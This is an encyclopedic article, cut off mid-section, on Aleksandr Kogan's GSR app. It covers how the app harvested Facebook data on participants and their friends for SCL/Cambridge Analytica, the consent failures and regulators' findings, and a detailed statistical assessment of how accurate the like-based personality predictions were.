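# Aleksandr Kogan, Global Science Research and the thisisyourdigitallife App

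## How Kogan came to work for SCL

Aleksandr Kogan is an American psychologist who collected Facebook data on tens of millions of people for a British political consultancy, SCL Elections Ltd (SCL), while he held a post at the University of Cambridge. He worked through Global Science Research Ltd (GSR), a company he set up in May 2014 with a colleague, Joseph Chancellor. That summer, SCL paid for a survey firm to recruit people, who received a few dollars to answer a survey and log in to Facebook through GSR's app. The app copied data from their profiles and those of their Facebook friends, who had never used it. GSR then estimated each person's personality from the public pages they had liked, and passed the estimates and some of the data to SCL.

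The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Kogan in December 2019. In its *Complaint*, the FTC alleged that 250,000 to 270,000 people logged in through the app and that these users had 50 to 65 million friends. It also alleged that SCL, which signed the contracts with GSR, was acting for Cambridge Analytica, an American company formed in December 2013 to sell voter profiling and marketing services. Alexander Nix headed both companies, which belonged to SCL Group.

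Newspapers and Facebook have usually called the app "thisisyourdigitallife". Kogan says this is an error, because the app that collected the data for SCL was called GSR App, and only a few hundred people used the later version with the better-known name.

### Kogan's research and his link with Facebook

Kogan was born in Moldova and moved to the United States at seven. He received his doctorate in Hong Kong in 2011 and came to Cambridge in 2012, where he founded the Cambridge Prosociality and Well-being Laboratory. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, Kogan (2018) told a committee of the British parliament that his academic work dealt with well-being, kindness and compassion.

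Kogan's link with Facebook came through his former adviser at Berkeley, who was consulting for the company, as he explained in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). During 2013 Facebook gave him counts of the friendships formed each month between every pair of countries, and figures on emoticon use by men and women of different ages. His laboratory used the data to study questions such as whether friendships between two countries predict how much one donates after a disaster in the other. *How Facebook played down ties to Cambridge Analytica figure*, a Washington Post report carried in the Daily Herald, gave a total of 57 billion friendships. The data consisted of totals and averages, so nobody could recover information about any individual from it. This limited its use to a psychologist and led Kogan to build his own app.

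### Personality from page likes

The method that interested SCL came from elsewhere in Cambridge. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, known as the Big Five or, from their initials, OCEAN: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale, so a person scores higher or lower on extraversion rather than being classed as an extravert or an introvert. Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire.

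Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, set out to estimate such scores without the questionnaire. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell worked at the university's Psychometrics Centre, which develops psychological tests, and Thore Graepel at Microsoft. They had 58,466 American volunteers, who had liked an average of 170 Facebook pages each. They built a table with a row for every person and a column for every page, and entered 1 where the person had liked the page and 0 elsewhere. A standard technique, singular-value decomposition, then reduced each row to 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, which summarise the person's pattern of likes. Finally they fitted a linear regression to the volunteers' questionnaire results:

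score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Once the weights in the formula (the β values) are known, anyone with a list of a person's likes can compute a rough estimate of that person's score, even if the person has never answered any questions. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies and governments could apply such predictions to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge.

The volunteers came from myPersonality, a Facebook quiz that Stillwell had started in 2007, before he joined the Centre. According to WIRED magazine, 6 million people had taken part by 2012, and 30 to 40 per cent of them also agreed to share their Facebook data. The quiz took no data from their friends. Its terms allowed business use and disclosure to third parties in anonymous form, but the Centre prohibited commercial use when it began to license the dataset to other academics in 2013.

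### What Facebook allowed apps to collect

Outside apps obtain data from Facebook through the Graph API, an interface. The user logs in, Facebook displays the kinds of data the app is requesting, and if the user agrees, the app can retrieve them. Under version 1 of the interface, the app could also request data about the user's friends, including their birthdays, locations and page likes. It received whatever the user could see and the friends' privacy settings allowed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, noted in its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) that the default settings allowed this collection, so friends had to change them to prevent it. Kogan estimated that each participant gave access to data about 200 to 300 friends on average.

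Facebook announced the end of this arrangement on 30 April 2014. Writing for the company in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0*, Spehar (2014) said people were often surprised that a friend had shared their information with an app. Version 2 of the API applied to new apps from that day, and existing apps had a year to switch. After that, App Developer Magazine explained, the permissions for friends' data would disappear, and an app requesting a user's friend list would receive only the friends who also used the app.

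Kogan's app already existed, so it kept access to friends' data until spring 2015. The FTC alleged that this made him an appealing partner for SCL. The dates only partly support this claim. SCL first contacted Kogan in January or February 2014, some months before Facebook announced the change, so the one-year grace period for existing apps cannot explain that first contact. But by the time the parties signed a contract in June, SCL could no longer have obtained the same data by registering a new app. The ICO found that the GSR App collected most of its data during the grace period.

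The ICO had evidence that Kogan, already in contact with SCL, applied under his Cambridge credentials to move the app to version 2 early, saying he wanted data for research. The request might have led Facebook to look more closely, but Facebook rejected it on 7 May 2014 and left his existing access in place.

### One app under three names

Kogan wrote the first version of the app in 2013 and named it the CPW Lab App, after his laboratory. It was a small piece of code behind a login button that he placed in online surveys. Commercial survey firms recruited the participants, who received a few dollars each, and Kogan estimated that 5,000 to 15,000 people logged in. Under the app's terms, the data were for academic purposes. The laboratory stored no names, but it collected the demographic details and page likes of participants' friends.

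For a few studies of how people express emotion, the laboratory also collected private messages. Kogan put the number of participants at 1,000 to 2,000, and Facebook's figure, quoted in Varsity's *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to ‘very sensitive, private’ Facebook messages*, was about 1,500. Kogan has said that the consent form mentioned the messages explicitly and has stressed that he took them only from participants, but Facebook later warned users that messages they had exchanged with participants might be included. Kogan told Varsity that the messages stayed on a server in his laboratory and that the SCL project used a separate database in Oregon. The FTC's list of the data that the GSR App took is consistent with this, as it does not include messages. The ICO's account is less consistent with it, because the ICO described how Kogan turned the CPW Lab App into the GSR App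 and then included Facebook messages among the data that the app could collect from its users.

The table below is based on Kogan's written evidence. Christopher Wylie dealt with Kogan on SCL's behalf before leaving to start Eunoia, the company in the last column.

| Name | Dates | Users | Paid? | Terms | Who received the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPW Lab App | 2013 to early summer 2014 | 5,000–15,000 | Yes | Academic use | Kogan's laboratory |
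| GSR App | Summer 2014 | 200,000–300,000 | Yes | Commercial; GSR may sell and license the data | SCL (part of the data, with personality scores); Eunoia; Kogan's laboratory (anonymised copy); researchers in Toronto (predictions only) |
| thisisyourdigitallife | From late 2014 | A few hundred | No | Same commercial terms | Not SCL |

The programming stayed the same when the CPW Lab App became the GSR App. In late 2014 GSR revised the app into a quiz that analysed users' likes and told them about their own personalities. Kogan told the committee that a developer could change an app's name, description and terms with no obvious review by Facebook. This probably explains why the app's final name is also used for its earlier versions. WIRED, for instance, wrote that Kogan and Chancellor recruited people in the summer of 2014 through "This Is Your Digital Life". The FTC called the version that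 ran that summer the GSRApp, which supports Kogan on that point. Kogan is the only source for the claim that the last version had few users.

### The negotiations of early 2014

A doctoral student at Cambridge who worked part-time for SCL introduced Kogan to Wylie. Kogan recalled that they first talked about advice on survey design and commercial datasets that SCL might share with a research institute he hoped to found. SCL was already interested in personality and was thinking of measuring it by telephone, with ten questions per call.

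Accounts differ on who first suggested Facebook. In June 2014 SCL's director of analytics wrote to the university that Kogan had raised the possibility of using social media to score personality when they met in London in January. The FTC alleged that Nix and his companies learned of the Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014 and then approached the academics through mutual contacts. Kogan said the idea emerged gradually, but he also told the committee that he and the two researchers from the Psychometrics Centre proposed collecting Facebook data along with the survey. It seems that SCL wanted personality scores and the Cambridge researchers supplied the method.

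Kogan first put Wylie in touch with Stillwell because SCL wanted to acquire the myPersonality dataset. Stillwell considered the offer and refused. Kogan said this was because Stillwell had told his users the data were for academic work. That is stricter than the terms WIRED quoted, which mentioned business purposes.

Stillwell, Kosinski and Kogan then proposed an alternative, in which Kogan would collect new data with his app and the Centre would run the data through its existing models to produce the scores. Wylie had mentioned a budget of about $2 million, and the Centre's share was to be $500,000. In his written evidence Kogan said that Stillwell and Kosinski had asked for this sum. In person he gave a different impression, and recalled thinking that "maybe we will give the Psychometrics Centre $500,000".

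SCL then reduced its offer to cover only data collection, which meant about $800,000 in fees to participants. Kogan suggested $100,000 for the Centre as a compromise. The Centre refused, and SCL told him to remove the Centre from the project.

John Rust, the Centre's director, complained to the university. As Kogan summarised the complaint, Rust believed that Kogan stood to receive $1 million and was cheating the Centre of its share. A member of the committee, Paul Farrelly, cited an email in which Rust had described the plan as a "get rich quick" scheme at the Centre's expense, and asked Kogan why he would write that. "Paranoia", Kogan replied. He argued that Rust had not believed SCL's budget cut was real, and that the contract later proved it was. On the first agreement he has a point, since SCL paid for the participants and GSR's reward was to keep the data. (A second agreement in 2015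 did bring GSR £230,000.)

In its *Statement on politics*, first published in March 2017, the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre gave a different account. It declared that it had never worked or collaborated with SCL, Cambridge Analytica or GSR, and that Kogan had never been part of the Centre. This is consistent with the other evidence about the outcome, but it omits the negotiations, and Kogan's connection to the Centre was closer than the wording suggests. WIRED reported that Rust had invited Kogan to the Centre's meetings from about 2012 and that Kogan had examined Kosinski's dissertation. In a March 2018 update, the Centre added that it had not known of the thisisyourdigitallife app until that month. Rust had warned the university in December 2014, however, that Kogan was using an app to collect data on millions of people for an election campaign. The two claims are compatible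 if the Centre meant only that it had not known the app by that name, the last of the three it used.

Rust presents himself as having seen the danger early. Kogan called this revisionist history and told WIRED that the Centre discovered an ethics violation only after it could not get back into the project. In its own account, WIRED also attributes the breakdown to money, but it reports that Stillwell and Kosinski declined to continue, whereas Kogan says SCL removed them. Kosinski and colleagues had published their warning a year before the dispute, so the Centre's concern about privacy was not necessarily a pretext.

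The Centre's researchers had also done commercial work before. The Nation's *Cambridge Analytica Showed Us the Dangers of ‘Academic Commercialism’* described a company that Kosinski and Stillwell founded in 2010, which charged advertising agencies $999 a month for a tool to target people by personality. It also described a 2013 app, run with the marketing firm CubeYou, whose terms included a request for data on users' friends. The Centre has maintained that no app it developed ever obtained such data. Its executive director, Vesselin Popov, told The Nation that CubeYou had made that version. He said that the Centre analysed only the likes of users and their friends, to show predictions to the user, and never stored or analysed the other kinds of data listed in the terms.

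### The founding of GSR

Without the Centre, Kogan's side had to both collect the data and model them. He incorporated GSR on 29 May 2014, and told the committee that he had set it up entirely for the SCL project. He said he had wanted a non-profit institute, and that Wylie advised him to form a for-profit company as well.

Kogan was chief executive of Global Science Research and owned half of it. Chancellor, who had come to his laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher and later took a job at Facebook, owned the other half until a third partner joined them. Both men could program and knew statistics, so they divided the work. Kogan, who had written the app's code, ran the app and collected the data, while Chancellor built the models that predicted personality scores from page likes. Kogan took little part in the modelling until about the second month. He said he needed one week to learn the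 machine learning it required, and that the Centre was wrong to think its models were worth more than the data.

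## How the data were collected and passed on

GSR and SCL signed their first contract on 4 June 2014, six days after Kogan incorporated GSR. Nix signed for SCL. GSR agreed to collect the Facebook profiles of participants and their friends in 11 US states, compute personality scores for them, and match the profiles to voter records that SCL would supply. SCL would then receive the matched records with the scores attached. GSR kept the original dataset and gave SCL a licence to access it.

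This description comes from the Federal Trade Commission's December 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*. Its statements are allegations, because a complaint sets out what the agency has reason to believe. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, from July 2019, gives the same account of the collection. The contract, which the parliamentary committee published, also supports it. Wylie noted in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* that the contract named Facebook as the source and covered friends' data, which he described as the method's main selling point.

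SCL paid for the work, and the FTC alleged that SCL and Cambridge Analytica also revised the app's terms, wrote some of the survey questions, discussed timing with the survey firm and helped match the results to voter records. Some questions dealt with national security, a topic that interested one of Cambridge Analytica's American clients. Nix allegedly reviewed questions and asked for particular Facebook data. The ICO also reported evidence that the company directly controlled how and how often GSR collected data.

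Kogan gave a similar account to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. He said that SCL sent him the questions for each wave of the survey without explaining them, and that he ran the survey and modelled the answers. He knew the work was for Republican campaigns but said he did not know which candidates.

### From the survey to the voter file

GSR and SCL began with a small trial to test whether they could match Facebook profiles to voter records and other public databases. Personality scores had little value to SCL unless it could link them to registered voters. According to the FTC, the trial succeeded, and GSR and SCL then expanded the collection through Qualtrics, a survey company in Provo, Utah.

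GSR ordered a conventional market research survey with a target of about 200,000 people, and Qualtrics recruited participants in four waves over the summer of 2014. Kogan told the committee that some people wrongly believed he had released a quiz that spread across Facebook by itself. He did not recall limiting recruitment to the 11 states in the contract. A participant in Virginia might have friends in West Virginia, so recruiting everywhere reached people in any one state faster.

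Kogan said the fees were $3 to $4 per participant. The ICO reported that participants received less than a dollar. Both figures could be right if Qualtrics kept the difference, but the FTC also described the payment as a few dollars.

Partway through the survey, participants reached a Facebook login button. After giving the GSR App permission, they returned to the Qualtrics site to finish the survey. The sources give different lists of the data the app took.

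| Source | From participants | From friends |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: data collected | Facebook User ID, gender, birth date, current city, friend list, page likes | Facebook User ID, name, gender, birth date, current city, page likes |
| Kogan: data collected | Name, gender, birth date, location, page likes | The same |
| ICO: data the app could collect | Public profile with name and gender, birth date, current city, page likes, tagged photographs, timeline and news feed posts, friend list, email addresses, messages | Public profile with name and gender, birth date, current city, page likes, tagged photographs |

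The ICO's list is the longest, probably because it covers everything the app had permission to request. GSR may not have taken all of it, and neither Kogan nor the FTC listed photographs, posts or email addresses.

GSR used the participants' survey answers and page likes to train a model, as Kosinski and his colleagues had done with their volunteers. It then applied the model to the likes of the participants' friends, who had not taken the survey.

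The same procedure could predict answers to other questions. Each wave contained different questions, and the FTC listed predictions about political orientation, enthusiasm for politics, voting frequency, loyalty to one party and views on controversial issues. Kogan said the modeller did not need to know what a question was, because the model treated each answer as a number.

Because a prediction from two or three likes would mean very little, GSR gave each score a confidence level based on how many pages the person had liked, and generally required at least 10. The last step was to match the profiles to SCL's voter records, which required GSR to identify people by details that appeared in both, such as name, birth date and city.

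### What people agreed to

About half of the participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. The FTC alleged that Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica responded by adding a statement at that point in the survey. The statement said GSR wanted participants' demographics and likes, and "will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information".

The app nevertheless took each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile. The FTC based its case on this false promise. Kogan's evidence suggests the promise was also false about names. He wrote that participants' data included names where available. When a committee member asked whether the commercial data, unlike the academic data, had names, he answered "Yes, sir".

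Participants could also follow a link on the login page to the GSR App's terms of service. The terms permitted GSR to "sell, licence (by whatever means and on whatever terms)" their data and to use it for any purpose. They also listed names among the data that GSR might collect from both the participant's profile and network, which contradicted the promise in the survey. Kogan quoted the terms in his evidence to Parliament and again in the US Senate, but did not mention the promise in either statement.

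The terms described the app's purpose as research into how Facebook data can predict other aspects of people's lives, and did not mention politics. Paul Farrelly, a member of the parliamentary committee, called this misleading. Kogan replied that politics was one of several purposes and that the wording was "broad and not specific enough", and he accepted that he should have insisted on adding politics. In his Senate testimony, *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, Kogan (2018) argued that such blanket consent was standard in the industry, and quoted Facebook's own terms as an example. He also said that it ran counter to true informed consent.

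Kogan has a stronger point about the login, where Facebook's list of the requested data included data about friends. This gave participants some notice that the survey would involve other people. But only participants saw this notice, the promise and the terms. Their friends never saw the survey and did not know that anyone was asking for their data.

Participants also could not agree on their friends' behalf, because someone who accepts a contract can license only their own data. Wylie made this argument about the terms, although by Kogan's account Wylie had supplied them. The friends' Facebook settings did allow apps to receive their data, often only because they had left the default in place, but leaving a setting unchanged is not agreement to the sale of one's data to a political consultancy. Facebook's rules at the time also limited apps to using such data to improve the service for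 their users.

The ICO reached a similar conclusion. In July 2018 it found that participants' consent was not sufficiently informed, particularly for the data of friends. In November it added that neither the participants nor their friends had been told that Cambridge Analytica would receive their data, use it for political campaigning and draw inferences about their political opinions. It found no valid consent and no other legal basis for what the company did. British law applied, even though most of the people were American, because a British company had processed the data in the UK. The ICO said it would have imposed a substantial fine if the company had not gone into administration.

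The FTC made a narrower charge, accusing Kogan and Nix of deceiving participants about the collection of identifiable information. It brought no separate charge over participants' friends, who had read no statement from GSR that the FTC could call false.

### How many people, and at what cost

Published figures for the number of people affected range from 30 million to 87 million, mostly because they measure different things.

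| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000–270,000 | Participants in the US | FTC |
| Up to about 320,000 | Users of the app | ICO |
| 2–3 million | People in the 11 states whose data GSR delivered | Kogan |
| About 30 million | Personality profiles that SCL received | Kogan |
| 50–65 million | Friends whose data the app collected | FTC |
| Up to 87 million | Users and friends worldwide whose data the app accessed | Facebook's estimate, cited by the ICO |

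With 270,000 participants, Kogan's average of 200 to 300 friends each gives:

270,000 × 200 = 54 million

270,000 × 300 = 81 million

These totals count some people more than once, because two participants may have the same friend. The number of distinct friends should therefore be lower, and the FTC's figure of 50 to 65 million is plausible.

Facebook's estimate of 87 million covers users around the world, including at least one million in the UK. Dividing it by the ICO's figure of 320,000 app users gives about 270 people per app user, which is within Kogan's range. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit, and the ICO wrote "up to 87 million".

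The figure of 30 million is lower because SCL wanted American voters. Kogan said that GSR gave SCL data only on people who reported a location in the United States, and the FTC counted at least 30 million identifiable US consumers among the friends. GSR may also have lacked enough likes to score some of the other friends. Nearly all of the 30 million had predicted scores, because only the participants took a personality test. The ICO described the 30 million as people whose test results GSR had paired with Facebook data, which cannot be literally true.

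Accounts of the cost also differ. The FTC alleged that SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid all the costs of running the app and analysing the data, which came to "over five hundred thousand dollars". Kogan put the payments to Qualtrics alone at about $800,000. The two statements are compatible, since the FTC gave only a minimum. Kogan's figure also fits his other numbers, as 270,000 participants at $3 each would cost $810,000. (The transcript of his oral evidence once has £800,000, which is probably a slip.)

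SCL paid Qualtrics's invoices directly. Kogan recalled that SCL also gave GSR perhaps £10,000 or £20,000 for servers, and that GSR made no profit on the first agreement. If $800,000 bought data on 50 to 65 million friends, each profile cost between 1.2 and 1.6 cents. The 30 million profiles that SCL received cost about 2.7 cents each, not counting SCL's later payment to GSR.

### What SCL received

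GSR's first delivery, in late 2014, contained demographic information on participants and their friends in the 11 states, their personality scores and a limited number of other predictions. Kogan estimated that it covered 2 to 3 million people, so around nine-tenths of the 30 million profiles must have come later.

In January 2015 the companies signed a second agreement, for the other 39 states. GSR supplied the same kinds of demographic information but fewer personality analyses, and SCL paid it £230,000. Kogan said that he never drew a salary from GSR and that the company spent the money on developing a product that never had any customers, on Twitter data, and on lawyers to negotiate with Facebook.

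An addendum followed in April 2015. SCL had chosen about 500 Facebook pages, including those of politicians and celebrities, and wanted to know which of these pages each person had liked. GSR finished sending this data in May, and the two companies then stopped working together. The ICO counted at least four disclosures to SCL, so GSR probably sent some of the material in parts.

Kogan said he sent the results as password-protected files and the password separately, and that GSR handed over the second set on a hard drive. The ICO described a secure "drop-zone" from which the company extracted the data it wanted, but also found that the company had failed to ensure secure transfers between itself and outside contractors. Wylie said he had given the committee examples of both companies sending personal data by unencrypted email.

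The main disagreement is over how much of the original Facebook data SCL obtained. Kogan wrote that GSR never gave SCL "the raw Facebook data containing all of the Likes". He said SCL received only demographic details, predictions and the likes for the 500 selected pages, which made up about 4 per cent of each friend's likes. But the FTC alleged that GSR also gave SCL the Facebook data it had used to train the personality model, under the April addendum.

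The two accounts conflict over participants but may not conflict over their friends. GSR trained the model on participants, because only they had answered the survey. According to the FTC, SCL received the likes of up to 270,000 participants. Kogan's statement that SCL never had the full likes makes no exception for participants, so one of the accounts must be wrong about them. Even if the FTC is right, Kogan could still be correct about the participants' tens of millions of friends. His summary of what SCL received is also incomplete, because it leaves out the information on who was friends with whom, which he mentions earlier in the same document.

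Although the training data covered relatively few people, SCL could have used the participants' likes and survey answers to build its own models, then applied those models to everyone else's likes for the 500 pages. The ICO found that SCL's data scientists built further models from GSR's material, but it did not say whether they used the training data.

According to Wylie, Cambridge Analytica defended itself by saying that GSR had supplied "derivatives, not Facebook data". Wylie rejected the distinction and compared a derivative to an English translation of a French text. That comparison is too strong for personality scores, because nobody can work out from five numbers which pages a person liked. But the defence still fails, because Kogan himself said that SCL also received names, birth dates and locations from Facebook, and later the selected likes.

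### The other copies

The largest known transfer went to Eunoia, Wylie's company. In the summer of 2014 GSR agreed to exchange its data for commercial datasets that Wylie said he could provide. Neither company paid the other. According to Kogan, Eunoia received all the GSR App data on people who reported a US location, including their full page likes and the links between friends, along with some of GSR's personality analyses. This included the raw data that Kogan said he withheld from SCL. He said that Wylie never delivered the commercial datasets, and that GSR cancelled the agreement in February or March 2015 and told Eunoia to destroy the data.

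Kogan's laboratory at Cambridge received its anonymised copy under a data transfer agreement. The predictions that GSR gave to a collaborator at the University of Toronto were also anonymised and covered only participants. The ICO had evidence of all three transfers and believed that Kogan had also shared data with others, whom it did not name.

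## How accurate the scores were and what use was made of them

GSR had to predict personality from a large, mostly empty table of users and the pages they liked. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Facebook had more than 150 million pages, and any one person had liked only a tiny fraction of them. Most pages had too few fans among the participants for a regression to give each one a reliable weight. The usual solution is to reduce the table to far fewer dimensions first, as Kosinski and colleagues did when they summarised each volunteer's likes in 100 numbers.

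Matthew Hindman, who studies how digital firms build audiences, explained the technique in The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*. He compared it with a method for predicting how Netflix customers would rate films. That method gives every film and every customer a position on several dimensions. One dimension might run from slow films to action films, and customers near the action end should like films near the same end. The dimensions come from patterns in the ratings, so they need not match any named category. In one early model, the most important dimension grouped customers who loved *Pearl Harbor* and *The Wedding Planner* and hated *Lost in Translation*.

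Hindman emailed Kogan to ask whether GSR had applied this technique to page likes, as Kosinski and colleagues had. "We didn't exactly use SVD", Kogan replied, referring to the singular-value decomposition in the published study. He said SVD can perform poorly when some users have many more likes than others. He said GSR had developed its own technique, which he called "a multi-step co-occurrence approach" and did not describe further, though he confirmed that it reduced the likes to fewer dimensions. Hindman was surprised that GSR had developed its own technique, since the published one seemed just as accurate.

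Such a model uses personality data only in the last step, the regression. The dimensions combine age, education, politics and everything else that affects what people like. Hindman pointed out that a group the model scores as low in openness and high in neuroticism might equally be described as less educated older Republican men. He also argued that deleting the Facebook data achieves little if someone keeps the model. The weights alone don't identify anyone, but whoever has them can still score new people from their likes.

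### Kogan's accuracy figures

In an email to colleagues on 18 March 2018, published in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, Kogan wrote that the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.3 for all five traits. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When people take a Big Five questionnaire twice, their two results correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8, according to The Conversation. Predictions made by flipping a coin would have a correlation of 0, so The Outline was wrong to take 0.3 to mean 30 per cent accuracy and conclude that the model was basically no better than a coin flip.

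In his written evidence, Kogan estimated that GSR was right about all five traits for about 1 per cent of people and wrong about all five for about 6 per cent. He did not define "right" there or when he testified. One simple definition fits his figures. Suppose each trait is divided into thirds (low, middle and high), and a prediction is right if it puts the person in the correct third. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.3, this happens about 42 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. If the five traits are independent:

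all five right: 0.42⁵ ≈ 1.3%

all five wrong: 0.58⁵ ≈ 6.6%

Under the same definition, random guessing would get all five traits right for 0.4 per cent of people and all five wrong for 13 per cent. Even a second questionnaire whose scores correlated at 0.75 with the first would put only about 9 per cent of people in the same third on every trait. Kogan's figure of 1 per cent makes the scores sound worse than they were, because getting all five traits right is hard.

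Kogan also gave the committee a comparison with guessing Americans' ages, which he said average 41. All four of his figures follow from a correlation of 0.3 if the standard deviation of ages is 19 years.

| Method | Typical error, by Kogan's account | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27 years | 19 × √2 = 26.9 |
| Guess 41 for everyone | 19 years | 19 |
| Model as accurate as GSR's | 18 years | 19 × √(1 − 0.3²) = 18.1 |
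| The same model with its predictions spread out | 22 years | 19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.3)) = 22.5 |

The last row is explained by how GSR adjusted the scores. A weak model predicts that nearly everyone is close to average, because this keeps the expected error low. Those predictions look unrealistic, so GSR spread the scores out to resemble the real range of personalities. This increased the error, which is why Kogan could say the scores were less accurate than assuming everyone is average.

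However, spreading the scores out does not change anyone's place in the ranking, so a campaign that wanted the most extraverted fifth of voters would select the same people either way. At a correlation of 0.3, most of the selection would be wrong, as Kogan said, but about 33 per cent of those selected would belong to that fifth, compared with 20 per cent in a random selection. A campaign that assumed everyone was average would have no way to select anyone.

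### Sumpter's test

David Sumpter, a mathematician at Uppsala University, did not have GSR's data, so he tested the method on a teaching dataset from myPersonality, Stillwell's earlier Facebook quiz. His written testimony for a June 2018 hearing appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025). The dataset contained the likes and personality test results of 110,728 people in the United States. Sumpter used only the 19,742 who had liked more than 50 pages.

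The correlations he cited from the work of Kosinski and colleagues were 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.30 for agreeableness and neuroticism, and 0.29 for conscientiousness. To show what these mean in practice, he repeatedly picked two people at random and checked whether the model and the questionnaire agreed on which of them scored higher. They agreed about 60 per cent of the time on neuroticism, 67 per cent on openness, and 58 to 63 per cent on the other three traits. Chance would give 50 per cent.

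These results are close to what the correlations imply. For any two people, take the difference between their questionnaire scores and the difference between their predicted scores. The model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation r, the probability of this is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.3, arcsin(r) is 0.305 radians, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.097, or about 60 per cent. For r = 0.43 it gives 64 per cent, slightly below the 67 per cent that Sumpter found for openness.

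The conditions of Sumpter's test were probably more favourable to the method than those of GSR's project. Only 18 per cent of the people in his dataset had more than 50 likes, whereas GSR generally accepted anyone with at least 10. He concluded that the models were too inaccurate to profile individuals and target them in an election.

Political preference was much easier to predict. When Sumpter picked one Democrat and one Republican, the model identified the Republican in eight of nine attempts. After he removed obvious pages, such as those of politicians, it was still right 85 per cent of the time using combinations of the remaining likes. For example, a Lady Gaga fan who also liked Starbucks and country music was more likely to be a Republican, while one who liked Alicia Keys and Harry Potter was more likely to be a Democrat. Kosinski and colleagues had also reported 85 per cent.

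The gap between the party and personality results is partly due to how the test paired people. Every political pair contained one person from each party, while the two people in many of the personality pairs must have had nearly equal scores. Only 4,744 of the 19,742 people had stated a preference for either party, and Sumpter noted that the result is no evidence about the rest. Campaigns gain little from identifying committed supporters, whose votes they can already count on.

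Kogan gave Hindman no accuracy figure for party preference. Hindman inferred that GSR's model must have been at least as good as the published one, and thought that adding some data on friends or demographics would raise its accuracy above 90 per cent. If he is right, GSR's data were a better guide to voters' politics than to their personalities.

### Whether the work was worth "literally, nothing"

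Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee, asked Kogan what the value of the project had been. Kogan answered, "Given what we know now, nothing. Literally, nothing." He then clarified that he meant its value for Facebook advertising.

Kogan described a cheaper way to reach extraverts. An advertiser could pay 10,000 people to take a personality test and give their email addresses, then upload the addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted. Facebook would find these people and build a "lookalike audience" of users who resembled them. The advertiser would need no data on anyone's friends, and Facebook could search all its users and draw on far more than their page likes. SCL's data covered 30 million people, which Kogan estimated was only 15 per cent of the population.

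This is a good argument against using GSR's scores for Facebook advertising, but Kogan made it with hindsight. He told the committee that he had known little about Facebook's advertising system in 2014 and that SCL had never mentioned such a plan.

The argument also leaves out other ways to reach voters. GSR matched its scores to named people in the voter file, so a campaign could use them to decide whose door to knock on. It could not use a lookalike audience this way, because those exist only inside Facebook. In a letter to Parliament of 2 October 2020, the ICO (2020) described a tool called Ripon, which SCL had commissioned from the Canadian company AggregateIQ for the 2014 midterm elections. Ripon was for canvassing door to door, by telephone and by email.

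SCL evidently valued the data. It had paid GSR £230,000 for the second delivery, and the ICO found that SCL wanted as much detail as possible about the 30 million people. Into 2015 SCL was also discussing repeating the survey so that it could train the models itself. SCL could have overestimated the data, however, and the ICO also found doubts inside the company about the accuracy of its predictions.

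Hindman pointed out that Kogan had an interest in playing down his work. However, Kogan's correlation of 0.3 is close to the published results, and Hindman considered it a bit low but plausible. Before the scandal of March 2018, Kogan had also told Sumpter that the method did not work, although newspapers had already reported on the project in December 2015. His accuracy figures are therefore credible, though they do not fully support his word "nothing".

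David Carroll, a design professor who was suing Cambridge Analytica for its data on him, suggested to The Outline that the company had improved the model during 2015 with data from its campaigns. Kogan thought more data would not solve the problem. In his age example, doubling the correlation to 0.6 would reduce the error only from 18 years to about 15. But it would also raise the share of correctly ranked pairs from 60 to 70 per cent, so the improvement would matter more to a campaign choosing whom to contact.

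Weak predictions can also be useful for large groups, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. Kogan used the data to study kindness and happiness, and found that kinder people tended to be happier in Utah but less happy in New York. His later company, Philometrics, tried to forecast survey answers for whole groups. A campaign might similarly benefit from selecting people on a large scale. If it chose the 6 million highest scorers on extraversion from 30 million people, about 2 million of them would really be in the most extraverted fifth, compared with 1.2 million if it chose 6 million people at random.

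Whether this wins votes depends on how people respond to messages tailored to their personality. In *Psychological Targeting*, Matz reported experiments in which consumer advertisements drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases when they matched people's extraversion or openness. Kogan told the Senate Commerce Committee that in the only study he knew of personality-tailored Facebook advertisements, fewer than 1 in 100 people clicked and fewer than 5 in 100 of those bought anything. He may have meant the same experiments. The two descriptions are compatible, since a 40 per cent increase on a rate below 1 per cent adds less than half a percentage point. The results also concern buying products, which is different from changing a vote.

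Matching a political message to a trait is also difficult. In a 2016 talk, Nix said that Cambridge Analytica told highly neurotic and conscientious voters that the right to bear arms was an insurance policy. Sumpter objected that the likes that predict neuroticism include Kurt Cobain, and that a Nirvana fan's anxieties are unlikely to be those of a gun owner protecting his family. The advertisement could therefore put off some of the people it was meant to persuade. Sumpter did not test this argument.

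### What SCL did with the scores

The best evidence comes from the ICO's letter, because its investigators could examine SCL's own equipment. They reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct how the company had processed its data. (The letter calls the app thisisyourdigitallife throughout, including the version that collected the data for SCL.)

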